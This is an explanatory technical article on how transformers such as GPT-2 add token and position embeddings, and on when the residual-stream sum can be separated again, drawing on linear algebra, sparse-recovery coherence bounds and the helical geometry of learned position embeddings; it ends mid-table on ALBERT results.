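# How transformers combine token and positional information in the residual stream

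## Token vectors, position vectors and the stream they are added to

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence, usually text, into a list of vectors and updates them layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and large language models have used versions of it since. Many transformers begin by looking up one vector for each word and another for its position in the sequence, then adding the two together number by number. Everything the network computes afterwards starts from that sum. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, want to know how much information from each vector can be recovered from the sum and which later parts of the network use that information.

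### The input sum

A language model works on tokens rather than words. A token is a short string (a whole word, a fragment of one, or a punctuation mark) from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Researchers often study GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019, because it is open and takes little compute to run. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, it has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, handles sequences of up to 1,024 positions, and uses vectors of 768 numbers. The length of these vectors is the model dimension, d.

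During training the model learns a row of 768 numbers for every token. Stacked up, these rows make the embedding matrix E, and a single row is a token embedding. The model also learns a row of 768 numbers for every place in the sequence, and those rows make the position matrix P, whose single row is a position embedding. If token t stands at position i, the vector that enters the first layer is

x = E[t] + P[i].

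With three dimensions instead of 768, a token embedding of (2, 0, −1) and a position embedding of (0.5, 1, 0) would add up to (2.5, 1, −1). The same token one position later has the same token embedding but a different position embedding.

E holds about 38.6 million numbers and P fewer than 0.8 million, or about 2 per cent of the total. Together the tables have 51,281 rows, and the model can form more than 51 million different sums by adding a row of E to a row of P. BERT, a model for filling in missing words that Google published in 2018, adds a third vector, which marks the segment of the input a token belongs to.

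### Why attention needs to learn about order

Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. An attention layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at position i with the key at position j by taking their dot product: multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the products. Dividing by the square root of the key's length in coordinates gives the attention score,

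s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d_h,

where d_h is 64 in GPT-2 small. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into positive weights that sum to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The output at position i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs several such computations side by side, each with its own matrices, and each one is an attention head. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in every layer.

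This computation does not use position. An example is the sequence "dogs chase", with each word treated as one token and no position embeddings. If the query of "dogs" scores 0 against its own key and 1.1 against the key of "chase", the softmax gives weights of about ¼ and ¾, and the output at "dogs" is a quarter of the value of "dogs" plus three quarters of the value of "chase". Reversing the words changes only the order of the two vectors in the list. The query, keys and values still come from the same token embeddings, so the scores, the weights and the output at "dogs" stay the same.

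Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, a survey, states the general rule. Let X be the list of input vectors and let Π be any reshuffling of that list. Then

Attn(ΠX) = Π Attn(X),

which means that shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way and does nothing else. More layers do not help, because the other operations in a transformer treat each position separately and identically.

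A causal mask provides some information about order without any position embedding. Models that predict the next token, such as GPT-2, set the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The attention output at "dogs" is therefore its own value in "dogs chase" but a mixture of both words' values in "chase dogs". A single layer captures only part of the order. In a three-word sequence, for example, swapping the first two words leaves the output at the third unchanged. BERT has no causal mask because it has to use context on both sides of a missing word, so without position embeddings it would treat a sentence as a bag of words.

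### The origin of adding

Vaswani and colleagues did not learn their position vectors. They computed them from sines and cosines:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

Each pair of coordinates traces a circle as the position increases. The fastest pair completes a turn in about 6.3 positions and the slowest in close to 63,000. Vaswani and colleagues chose these functions because, for any fixed offset, the vector at the shifted position is a linear function of the vector at the original one, which they hoped would make it easy for the model to attend by relative distance. They also tried learned position embeddings and found nearly identical results. They kept the sinusoids because those might extend to sequences longer than any in training, whereas a learned table has no vectors for positions past its last row.

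The same passage gives much less explanation for the choice of addition. It states only that the position vectors have the same dimension as the token embeddings "so that the two can be summed".

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Since sin² + cos² = 1, every sinusoidal position vector has the same length, 16 when d is 512, and the cosine similarity of two of them depends only on the distance between their positions. In a toy version with eight dimensions, it is 0.88 for neighbouring positions and 0.42 for positions ten apart. Two vectors with a cosine similarity close to zero are near-orthogonal, so a component that uses a dot product to measure the size of one will pick up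 little of the other.

### The residual stream

After the input sum, a transformer never replaces its vectors wholesale. Each layer computes something and adds the result to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running total at each position the name residual stream, and described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. For GPT-2 small, with its 12 blocks, the stream at the end is

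x_final = E[t] + P[i] + (12 attention outputs) + (12 MLP outputs).

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the second half of each block. It processes each position separately, multiplying the vector there by a matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplying the result by a second matrix.

Before each attention layer and each MLP, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to a copy of the residual vector. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. The 2017 design normalized after each addition instead, but Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) note in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* that most modern models normalize before each layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything in LayerNorm except the division is a fixed linear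 operation plus a constant. The division makes token and position harder to study separately, because both parts are divided by the same standard deviation, which depends on both.

Dozens of components write to the stream, and Elhage and colleagues propose that they keep their outputs separate by using different subspaces. A subspace is a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling, such as a plane through the origin of three-dimensional space. An attention head in a large model reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so two heads can easily use subspaces that don't overlap. Whatever a component writes into a subspace stays there until another component writes its negative. A subspace need not line up with particular coordinates, and the model would behave the same if the whole stream were rotated along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to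 it.

Researchers use singular directions to find which subspace a set of vectors occupies. For the 1,024 rows of P, the first singular direction is the line through the origin that maximizes the sum of the squared lengths of the rows' projections onto it. Each later direction does the same among the lines perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The singular values are the square roots of these sums. If a few are large and the rest are tiny, the rows lie almost entirely in a small subspace, however many coordinates they have. Principal component analysis is the same procedure, except that it normally subtracts the average row first. Elhage and colleagues ran it on token embeddings in models with a large d and found the embeddings concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for other uses.

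Elhage and colleagues developed their 2021 account of the stream on models that did not add P to it. Those models added sinusoids to the vectors only when computing queries and keys, so position influenced where a head attended, but the sinusoids never entered the stream. The account still applies to GPT-2, which does add P to the stream.

### Which models add a position vector

Adding a learned position vector was the common choice for a few years but no longer is. In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe the move from the fixed sinusoids of 2017 to the learned vectors of GPT-2, BERT and Meta's OPT models, and then to rotary position embedding (RoPE), which they call the standard choice for modern language models. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so their dot product depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

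| Scheme | Where position enters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | Sum with the token embedding | GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT, OPT |
| Relative bias | A learned number per head and distance range, in the attention score | T5 |
| ALiBi | A penalty in the attention score that grows with distance | BLOOM, MPT |
| Rotary (RoPE) | A rotation of queries and keys | Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma |
| No explicit encoding | Only implicitly, through layers that process tokens in order | Kimi K3 |

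Most of these entries come from Li's survey, which covers models disclosed up to August 2026. The entries for MPT and Mistral come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Li wrote the survey with the help of OpenAI's Codex, so individual entries should be treated with some caution, but the shift towards rotary schemes is clear. Even ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, uses RoPE, which "carries no input-level position term" (*Beyond Sequence Order*, 2026). The developers of several well-known models have not disclosed which scheme they use. OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's, and Li does not infer it from earlier GPT models.

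Only the models in the first row of the table add a position vector to the residual stream. In the other models, the layers have to add positional information to the stream. A finding about how GPT-2 separates token from position therefore covers only one family of designs. Some evidence suggests that the family matters for other properties too. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) compared 12 models and sorted them by whether the processing under study was concentrated or distributed. Of the architectural variables it compared, only the position scheme matched this split.

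### What the sum seems to lose

Addition normally loses information. A sum of 12, for example, could come from 5 and 7 or from 10 and 2. The same seems to be true of the input to the first layer of GPT-2 small, where a token embedding and a position embedding, with 1,536 numbers between them, are added to give 768. For any vector chosen as the token part, there is another vector that would produce the same sum.

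*Positional Encoding* (2023), a post on the weblog Computational Complexity, asked, as most newcomers do, why transformers add the token and position vectors instead of concatenating them, which would give each its own coordinates. It also asked whether adding position muddles the token information. The writer found no good reason for addition except that it works, but guessed that training might shrink some parts of the token embedding so that position stands out. A reader replied that concatenation would force the whole network to reserve a fixed number of dimensions for position, whereas addition lets training decide the split, provided the network can still recover both parts from the sum.

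If the first layer could not recover the token and position vectors from their sum, word identity or word order would be lost before any computation started, and GPT-2 clearly has access to both. Recovery is possible in part because each vector must be one row of a fixed table and so cannot take arbitrary values.

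## When a sum of two vectors can be taken apart

### Addition as concatenation plus a linear map

Adding a token embedding to a position embedding is the same computation as concatenating two codes and multiplying the result by one learned matrix. The codes are one-hot, meaning that each is a string of zeros with a single 1 marking the item's place in a list. In GPT-2 small the two codes end to end have 51,281 entries, one for each row of E and P, and exactly two of them are 1. Put E on top of P to form a single matrix M. Multiplying the long code by M selects one row from each table and adds them:

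[onehot(t), onehot(i)] M = E[t] + P[i].

The long code keeps token and position fully apart. Any mixing comes from M, and training sets every entry of M.

Concatenating two shorter vectors is a special case of addition. To give the token 700 coordinates and the position 68, an additive model with d = 768 can set the last 68 entries of every row of E and the first 700 entries of every row of P to zero, just as (4, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (4, 1, 2). An additive model can therefore produce every concatenated input of the same total width, along with many inputs in which the two parts share coordinates. In this strict sense, the reader's comment under *Positional Encoding* is correct that addition lets training decide the split.

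Another design concatenates the two full-length vectors into 2d numbers, then multiplies the result by a matrix W to get back to d. *Fusion Matters* (2026) compares this design with plain addition. If W₁ and W₂ are the left and right halves of W, the output is W₁E[t] + W₂P[i], which is still one vector for the token plus one for the position. If the model learns both embedding tables, W produces no inputs that plain addition couldn't, although the model may train differently. W matters more in *Fusion Matters* because the position vectors are fixed sinusoids. Under plain addition, only the token embeddings can adapt to the sinusoids, whereas W₂ can stretch and turn the sinusoids themselves.

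*An Empirical Audit of Input Encoders for Multi-Channel Signal Transformers* (2026) covers transformers for time series, where the position vector shares the residual stream with a vector for the input channel. A learned linear map applied to the sinusoidal position vectors rotated them out of the subspace that the channel vectors occupied. The speech model Transformer-TTS instead multiplies its sinusoids by a single trained number, which can change their length but not their direction.

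### Distinct sums

The weakest sense in which a sum can come apart is that no two token–position pairs share it. Token t at position i collides with token u at position j when

E[t] − E[u] = P[j] − P[i],

that is, when a difference between two token embeddings exactly equals a difference between two position embeddings. The equation has to hold in all 768 coordinates at once, and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability zero. GPT-2 small's 51 million possible sums make about 1.3 quadrillion pairs to check, but a finite number of zero probabilities still adds up to zero.

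A similar result holds deeper in the network. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for almost all parameter settings, each choice of token at a fixed position after fixed text leads to a different vector at any given layer. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical study of how models use prompts, also relies on distinct embeddings. Its proof starts from well-separated token vectors and shows that adding the position vectors never gives two different token–position pairs the same embedding.

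Even when every sum is distinct, recovering the token and position from it can be hard. The probability argument also works for d = 1, where E and P would each be a single column and the 51 million sums would be points on a line. Nobody would expect a network to recover words from those points, and a 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer using 16-bit numbers would merge most of them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction for reconstructing text from a model's last-layer vectors. GPT-2 meets the conditions of a proof that only one text fits a given set of vectors, so the problem has a single correct answer, but "the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently". At the input, a table of all 51 million sums would be enough to recover token and position, but an attention head has only a few matrices to do it with.

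### A linear classifier for the token

A more useful requirement is that a linear classifier can identify the token regardless of its position. The classifier has a weight vector w_t and an offset b_t for each token t, and it picks the token with the highest score w_t · x + b_t.

The sums for one token form a cloud of 1,024 points, which is the set of position embeddings shifted by E[t]. Every token's cloud has the same shape, so the question is whether the shifts are large enough to pull the clouds apart. A flat boundary perpendicular to a direction w separates tokens t and u when

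w · (E[t] − E[u]) > max_i w · P[i] − min_i w · P[i].

The left side is the gap between the two tokens along w, and the right side is the spread of the positions along w. The classifier needs a direction like this for every pair of tokens.

A one-dimensional example with two tokens and three positions shows how separating the sum can succeed or fail. The position embeddings are fixed at 0, 1 and 2, while the token embeddings vary.

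| Token embeddings | Sums for the first token | Sums for the second token | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | The sums 1 and 2 each have two possible sources |
| 0 and 1.5 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | All six sums differ, but no threshold separates the tokens |
| 0 and 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | A threshold at 2.5 identifies the token |

In the last row, the gap of 3 exceeds the spread of 2. More tokens at 6, 9, 12 and so on would also work, so this kind of separation does not require a dimension for each token.

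Position is harder to read in that last row. As the sum runs from 0 to 5, the position runs 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, which is the remainder after dividing by 3. No straight line rises, falls back and rises again. The best-fitting line accounts for only 23 per cent of the variance in position, against 77 per cent of the variance in the token embedding. An MLP can do better, because it has a nonlinear step. With ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero,

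position = x − 3 · ReLU(x − 2) + 3 · ReLU(x − 3)

gives the right answer for all six sums. At x = 4, for example, it is 4 − 6 + 3 = 1. The formula in effect works out the token first and then subtracts it. Two hidden units are enough here, but the number would grow with the number of tokens on the line.

The length of the position embeddings affects this kind of classifier. Halving them to 0, 0.5 and 1 would make it work for the middle row of the table, because the spread would fall to 1 and the gap would still be 1.5. So a trained scalar like the one in Transformer-TTS can make a token easier to identify by shrinking the position embeddings, even though it doesn't change their direction. Shrinking them also weakens the position signal, so any other error in the vector distorts that signal more.

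### A linear map that returns each part

Identifying a token is easier than recovering its vector. Recovery requires one fixed linear map that returns the token vector from the sum, whatever the position, and another that returns the position vector.

Write ē for the average row of E and p̄ for the average row of P, and let e_t = E[t] − ē and p_i = P[i] − p̄ be the centred rows. The sum is then

x = (ē + p̄) + e_t + p_i,

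where the bracket is the same for every input, so the map can subtract it first. Suppose a matrix A turns e_t + p_i into e_t for every token and every position. Averaged over all positions, the centred position rows cancel, which leaves A e_t = e_t. It follows that A p_i = 0. The matrix A therefore leaves every centred token vector as it is and sends every centred position vector to zero.

The same must hold for their spans. The span of a set of vectors is the subspace of all vectors you can produce by scaling and adding them. If some nonzero vector lay in both spans, A would have to preserve it and also send it to zero, which is impossible. So exact recovery requires that the two spans meet only at zero, and this condition is also sufficient. It implies that their dimensions total at most d. In the one-dimensional example, both spans are the whole line, so their dimensions total 2 while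 d is 1, and exact recovery of both parts is impossible.

Mathematicians call a map such as A, which projects onto one subspace along another, an oblique projection. *Sampling and Reconstruction in Different Subspaces by Using Oblique Projections* (2013) gives the conditions under which such a projection exists and lengthens vectors by at most a fixed factor. In a finite-dimensional space, those conditions reduce to the one above. The factor depends on the angle between the subspaces.

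Two dimensions show why. Let the token part lie along (1, 0) with size a, and let the position part lie along (cos θ, sin θ) with size b. Then

x₁ = a + b cos θ and x₂ = b sin θ,

which gives b = x₂ / sin θ and a = x₁ − x₂ cos θ / sin θ. As the two directions close up, sin θ shrinks and any error in x₂ grows when the map divides by it. *On condition numbers of symmetric and nonsymmetric domain decomposition methods* (2019) gives the general rule: the worst-case magnification is 1/sin θ, where θ is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. At 90° errors keep their size. They double at 30°, grow 5.8 times at 10° and grow 57 times at 1°.

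At the input to the first layer, the only error is rounding. After that, every attention head and MLP adds to the stream, and these additions can act as noise for a component that reads only the token or only the position. Multiplying P by a scalar does not change the spans of the token and position vectors or the angle between them, so only rotating the position vectors helps separate the two here.

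### Orthogonal spans

The simplest case is when every centred token vector is perpendicular to every centred position vector. The angle θ is then 90°, and the oblique projection becomes a perpendicular one. Leaving out the constant, the squared length of the sum is |e_t|² + |p_i|².

Orthogonal spans make reading the sum simpler as well as more accurate. The dot product of the centred sum with e_t is |e_t|² + e_t · p_i, and the second term is zero only if the two vectors are perpendicular. If the spans are not orthogonal, a component has to read along a different direction, one perpendicular to all the position vectors but with a positive dot product with e_t. Training can find such a direction, so a network can still recover both parts exactly, but noise in the sum can be amplified by the factor 1/sin θ.

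When the token and position spans are orthogonal, adding the two vectors is also equivalent to concatenating them, up to a rotation of the stream. The rotation places the token span along the first coordinates and the position span along the last ones. Without it, the separation may not be visible in individual coordinates.

### Partial recovery when the token table fills the space

GPT-2's token embeddings span all 768 dimensions, so every position vector is also a linear combination of token vectors. The smallest angle between the token and position spans is therefore zero, and no linear map recovers both parts exactly. Any table with 50,257 rows and 768 columns should span the full space, unless training forced every row to have no component along some direction.

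But a direction can belong to the span even though hardly any token has a component along it. Recovery in practice depends on how much token variation and how much position variation each direction carries. Suppose that along a single direction the token parts have variance a, the position parts have variance b, and the token is independent of the position. The best linear estimate of the token part is then a/(a + b) times the centred value of the sum, and it recovers a share a/(a + b) of the token variance. For position the share is b/(a + b). In the one-dimensional example, a = 2.25 and b = 0.67, which gives the shares of 77 and 23 per cent.

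With many directions, either position or tokens can account for most of the variance in each one. For example, position might have variance 100 and tokens variance 1 in each of 30 directions, while in each of the other 738 directions tokens have variance 1 and position has 0.01. Both tables have full rank, so exact recovery is impossible, but a linear map can still recover about 95 per cent of the token variance and 99 per cent of the position variance. Almost all the token variance in the 30 position directions is lost, but most of the token variance lies in the other 738.

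These figures describe an invented model, but GPT-2's tables roughly follow the same pattern, with position concentrated in a few directions that the tokens use little. Separability is a matter of degree in such a model, so it is more useful to give a recovery error for each part than a yes or no answer.

A small recovery error is often harmless because the token part can only be one of 50,257 vectors. If the estimate is closer to the correct token's embedding than to any other, choosing the nearest embedding identifies the token exactly. The same holds for position, but neighbouring position embeddings are close together, so the error must be smaller.

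### The constant that belongs to neither table

The cosine similarity between a token embedding (a row of E) and a position embedding (a row of P) can be meaningless unless you first subtract each matrix's average row from its rows.

Choose any vector c, add it to every row of E and subtract it from every row of P. The input sum does not change:

(E[t] + c) + (P[i] − c) = E[t] + P[i].

Every layer after that receives the same input as before. GPT-2 also uses E at the output, where the score of token t as the next token is E[t] · y and y is the final vector after LayerNorm. The shift changes this score to E[t] · y + c · y. Because c · y is the same for every token, softmax cancels it and the predictions don't change.

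The cosines, however, can change completely. If two tokens are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and two positions are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), all four token–position cosines are 0. Adding c = (3, 3) to the tokens and subtracting it from the positions moves the tokens to (4, 3) and (2, 3) and the positions to (−3, −2) and (−3, −4), and the four cosines then lie between −0.92 and −1.00. A researcher who measured the raw rows would report orthogonal vectors for the first model and nearly opposite vectors for the second, although the two models make identical predictions. Subtracting the average row from each table returns all four cosines to 0.

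Training may still push c toward one value. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, favours values that keep both tables small. This effect is unrelated to how well the network can distinguish tokens from positions.

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, give the constant its own term. They average all of a model's vectors across many sequences to get the global mean. The position part is the average at each position minus the global mean, and the context part is the average within each sequence minus the global mean. Whatever remains is a residual. They compare the method to two-way analysis of variance, which statisticians use to separate the effects of two factors, such as soil and fertilizer, on a crop. For the input sum, the position part is p_i, apart from a small correction because some tokens are more common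 at certain positions, such as the start of a text.

The average subtracted from E can be the plain average of the table, which counts a rare token as much as a comma, or an average over running text, which weights tokens by how often they occur. The choice does not affect the spans, because they are generated by the differences between rows, which stay the same. It does affect individual cosines, so a cosine should be reported with the average used. LayerNorm subtracts a different mean, taken over the components of a single vector.

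### What chance alone produces

Even without any training, two random vectors in a space with many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. If a vector of length 1 has a random direction in d dimensions, its squared coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and a typical coordinate has size 1/√d. The cosine between this vector and any fixed vector is its coordinate along the fixed vector's direction, so the cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d.

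The spread is 0.036 for d = 768, 0.125 for d = 64 and 0.35 for d = 8. At d = 768, that is about 2° either side of a right angle, and about 95 per cent of random pairs are within roughly 4° of a right angle. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, prove that the distribution of angles among many random vectors approaches a bell curve around 90° as d grows, and that the chance of an angle far from 90° falls exponentially with d.

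They also work out the most extreme angles. GPT-2 small has 51.5 million token–position pairs, and with so many draws some cosines will be well above 0.036. A standard upper estimate for the largest of N random cosines, ignoring sign, is

√(2 ln(2N) / d),

which gives 0.22 here. A closer calculation puts the typical maximum at about 0.20. For all 1.3 billion pairs among the 51,281 rows of both tables, including token with token and position with position, it comes to about 0.22. These values assume that every row points in an independent random direction, which is true before training but not after.

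A cosine of 0.03 between a trained token embedding and a trained position embedding is what chance would give, so it cannot show that training moved the two closer to orthogonal.

A token can often be identified from the sum even if the embeddings point in random directions. Suppose the token and position embeddings all have length 1 and random directions, and a component takes the dot product of the sum with every token embedding. The correct token scores about 1, give or take 0.036. Each wrong token overlaps slightly with both parts of the sum and scores about 0, give or take 0.05, and the highest score among 50,256 wrong tokens is only about 0.2. If the position embeddings were ten times as long, the highest-scoring wrong token would typically score about 1.5, above the correct one. A classifier that first removed the position directions would still identify the correct token.

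Token and position embeddings can also be nearly orthogonal pair by pair even when the two sets span the same space. A random token embedding has about 0.036 of its length along any one position embedding. If the position embeddings span 30 dimensions, about √(30/768) = 0.20 of its length lies in their subspace. If they span all 768 dimensions, the whole token embedding lies in their subspace.

### The coherence condition

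Signal-processing researchers have studied a harder version of this problem. They start with a dictionary, which is a collection of more vectors than the space has dimensions, and a signal that is a weighted sum of a few of them. The task is to find those few vectors and their weights. For GPT-2, the dictionary would be the 51,281 rows of E and P, and the signal would contain two of them.

The condition depends on the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two different members. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, proved that a combination of k members is the only way to build the signal from that few if

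k < ½ (1 + 1/μ), or equivalently μ < 1/(2k − 1).

For two active vectors the coherence has to be below 1/3.

For k = 2, suppose two different pairs of dictionary vectors produced the same signal. Subtracting one combination from the other would give a combination of at most four vectors that adds up to zero, so those vectors would be linearly dependent. When the vectors are scaled to length 1, each row of their table of cosines has a 1 on the diagonal and at most three other entries, each smaller than 1/3 in absolute value. The absolute values of those other entries therefore add up to less than 1. Vectors are linearly independent if the diagonal entry in every row of this table is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the others, so the second pair cannot exist.

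The same threshold guarantees that a simple greedy method finds the answer, as Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) prove in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*. The method picks the dictionary vector with the largest absolute cosine to the signal, subtracts its best-fitting multiple, and repeats with what is left. If two vectors are active and the stronger has size s, the stronger vector's dot product with the signal is at least s(1 − μ), while any vector outside the pair reaches at most 2sμ. The first pick is therefore correct whenever 1 − μ > 2μ, or μ < 1/3. The method also tolerates some noise. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) show in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that with low enough coherence, the recovery error grows at most in proportion to the noise.

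A table of 51,281 independent random vectors in 768 dimensions would meet the condition for k = 2, since its coherence would be about 0.22. Trained tables do not meet it because some of their vectors are too similar. Nearby positions play almost the same role in a text, so their vectors resemble each other. Even the fixed sinusoids of the 2017 transformer give neighbouring positions a cosine of about 0.97 when d is 512. Training also gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary has separate entries for "dog" with and without a leading space, and others for capitalized and plural forms. With a coherence of 0.97, the theorem requires k < 1.02, so it covers a signal made of one vector but not two.

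Treating E and P as two dictionaries does not necessarily solve this. Kuppinger, Durisi and Bölcskei (2011), in *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery for Pairs of General Signal Sets*, derive a condition that uses the coherence within each dictionary as well as the coherence of the two combined. It can raise the permitted number of active vectors by up to a factor of two, but it gives no improvement when the closest pair of vectors in the combined collection lies inside one dictionary. Such a pair could be two neighbouring positions in P or two forms of one word in E.

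Recovery can still succeed when the condition fails. Coherence depends only on the worst pair of vectors in the dictionary, and it gives a pessimistic bound even for well-behaved dictionaries. Bruckstein and colleagues point out that in a dictionary of random vectors, no d vectors are linearly dependent, which guarantees a unique answer for up to d/2 active vectors. In 768 dimensions that is 384 vectors, compared with the two that coherence guarantees, though uniqueness alone gives no quick way to find them. The coherence theorem also covers sums of any two vectors with any weights, whereas GPT-2's input always has one vector from each table, each with weight 1.

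With those restrictions the distances between sums can be calculated directly. Let Δe = E[t] − E[u] be the difference between two token embeddings and Δp = P[i] − P[j] the difference between two position embeddings. The squared distance between the two sums is

|Δe|² + |Δp|² + 2 Δe · Δp.

If the two differences are perpendicular, the last term disappears and the sums are at least as far apart as the two token embeddings. Similar embeddings within one table then do limited harm. A noisy reading may confuse position 500 with position 501, or "dog" with its capitalized form, but an error in position does not cause an error about the word. The two kinds of information get mixed up only when a difference between token embeddings nearly cancels a difference between position embeddings, which requires the two to have similar lengths and point in nearly opposite directions.

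## The shape of learned position embeddings and their angle to token embeddings

The 1,024 learned position embeddings of GPT-2 small lie close to a smooth curve that needs only a few of the 768 available dimensions. Three principal directions hold about 90 per cent of the variance in P, and plotting the rows of P along those directions gives a helix that runs from the start of the context to its end.

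### The helix

An ideal helix has the formula

p(i) = (r cos ωi, r sin ωi, hi),

where r is the radius, ω is the angle it turns per position and h is the distance it climbs per position. Without the climb, the curve would return to the same vector after every full turn. Moving k positions along the helix always means turning by ωk and climbing by hk, whatever the starting point.

The trained curve only roughly follows this formula, and positions 0 and 1,023 are far from it. The first few positions are farther apart than later ones. The first 100 lie partly along other directions, so leaving out those 100 raises the share of variance that three directions can capture. Capturing nearly all of P takes about 30 singular directions. Along the leading ones, the coordinate varies roughly as a sine wave with position, at frequencies that differ between directions.

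The helix appears clearly in eight of nine separately trained GPT-2 models. Four of the nine are OpenAI's, one of each size, and Stanford researchers retrained the other five on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's training data. The exception is OpenAI's largest model, GPT-2 XL, whose curve only faintly resembles a helix. The Stanford curves are less regular than OpenAI's and have more turns, and three directions account for less of their variance.

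MLPs aren't necessary for the helix either, since *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* describes one in a small network without them. There too, the first and last positions are special. Position 0 has a negative dot product with its neighbours, and position 1,023 sits near the centre of the plot instead of on the curve. No later position attends to position 1,023, so its vector may have less use. Position 0 can attend only to itself, and in GPT-2 it also attracts attention from other positions. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) compares keys with the constant vectors that attention heads add to all their queries. In layers 4 to 11, the first position's keys line up with those constants, while the keys of other positions tend to point away from them.

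### Where the position directions fall among the token directions

Keeping position in a small subspace would not help much to separate it from token information if token embeddings also varied most in that subspace. Comparing the singular directions of the token and position embedding tables shows whether they do.

Let v₁ to v₇₆₈ be the singular directions of E, ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, and let u₁ to u₃₀ be the top 30 singular directions of P. The matrix

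Π = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u₃₀u₃₀ᵀ

is a projector. It keeps the part of a vector that lies in the span of those 30 directions and removes the rest. For each token direction, calculate the overlap

v_jᵀ Π v_j = (u₁ · v_j)² + … + (u₃₀ · v_j)².

The overlap of v_j with the position subspace is the share of v_j's squared length that lies in that subspace. It is 0 if v_j is perpendicular to the subspace and 1 if v_j lies inside it. The 768 overlaps add up to 30 because the token directions are perpendicular to one another and span the whole space, so training can change only how that total is distributed. With random position directions, each overlap would average 30/768, or about 0.04.

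In GPT-2 small, most of the total falls on the directions where the token embeddings have the least squared length. Comparing the directions one by one gives the same result, with the leading directions of each table, P and E, matching the trailing directions of the other. This pattern makes partial recovery work well. However, the overlaps alone do not give a recovery error, because they do not include how much each table varies along each direction.

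A small part of the total falls on the top token directions. The average token embedding probably explains some of this. The singular directions come from the uncentred table E, and the first is almost exactly the direction of E's average row. That row has large entries at many of the coordinates where the position embeddings vary most. Since this average is the same for every token, overlap with it causes no confusion between words and positions. Repeating the calculation on centred tables would show how much overlap is left.

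### Lengths and cosines

The length of GPT-2's position embeddings changes only moderately after the first 100 positions. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, found this in the small, medium and large models and connected it with LayerNorm. Leaving aside LayerNorm's learned weights and offsets, it divides the input sum by a number proportional to the length of the sum. If the token and position embeddings are perpendicular and every position embedding has length C, that length is

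|E[t] + P[i]| = √(|E[t]|² + C²),

which depends on the token but not on its position. LayerNorm then rescales a given word by the same factor wherever it stands.

The embeddings don't have to be exactly perpendicular for this to work. A cosine of c changes the squared length of the sum by at most a fraction c, because 2|a||b| cannot exceed |a|² + |b|². The largest token–position cosine Gibson found was 0.15, which lengthens the sum by no more than about 7 per cent. It came from a glitch token, a vocabulary entry that rarely occurs in the training text and that models handle oddly.

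Gibson's maximum of 0.15 is little evidence that training pushed the two tables apart, because it is at the low end of the range expected by chance. With independent random vectors, the largest cosine would be about 0.20. GPT-2's position embeddings are far from independent, which reduces the effective number of draws. If all 1,024 of them were the same vector, only the 50,257 tokens would count as separate draws, and the largest cosine would be about 0.15. The chance value for a smooth curve should fall between these two figures. Centring the tables could raise or lower Gibson's result. The overlap calculation is better evidence, because chance would spread the total of 30 evenly instead of concentrating it where tokens vary least.

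### Other models with learned positions

*Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure* (Wennberg and Henter, 2024) applies principal component analysis to the embeddings of twelve versions of BERT and ALBERT. ALBERT is a more compact relative of BERT that looks up embeddings of only 128 numbers and then expands them. In all twelve models, the position embeddings vary along far fewer directions than the token embeddings do.

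| Embeddings | Coordinates | Position variance in top 3 directions | Directions for half the position variance | Directions for half the token variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base v2 | 128 | 44% | 4 | 39 |
| ALBERT xxlarge v2 | 128 | 29% | 6 | 39 |
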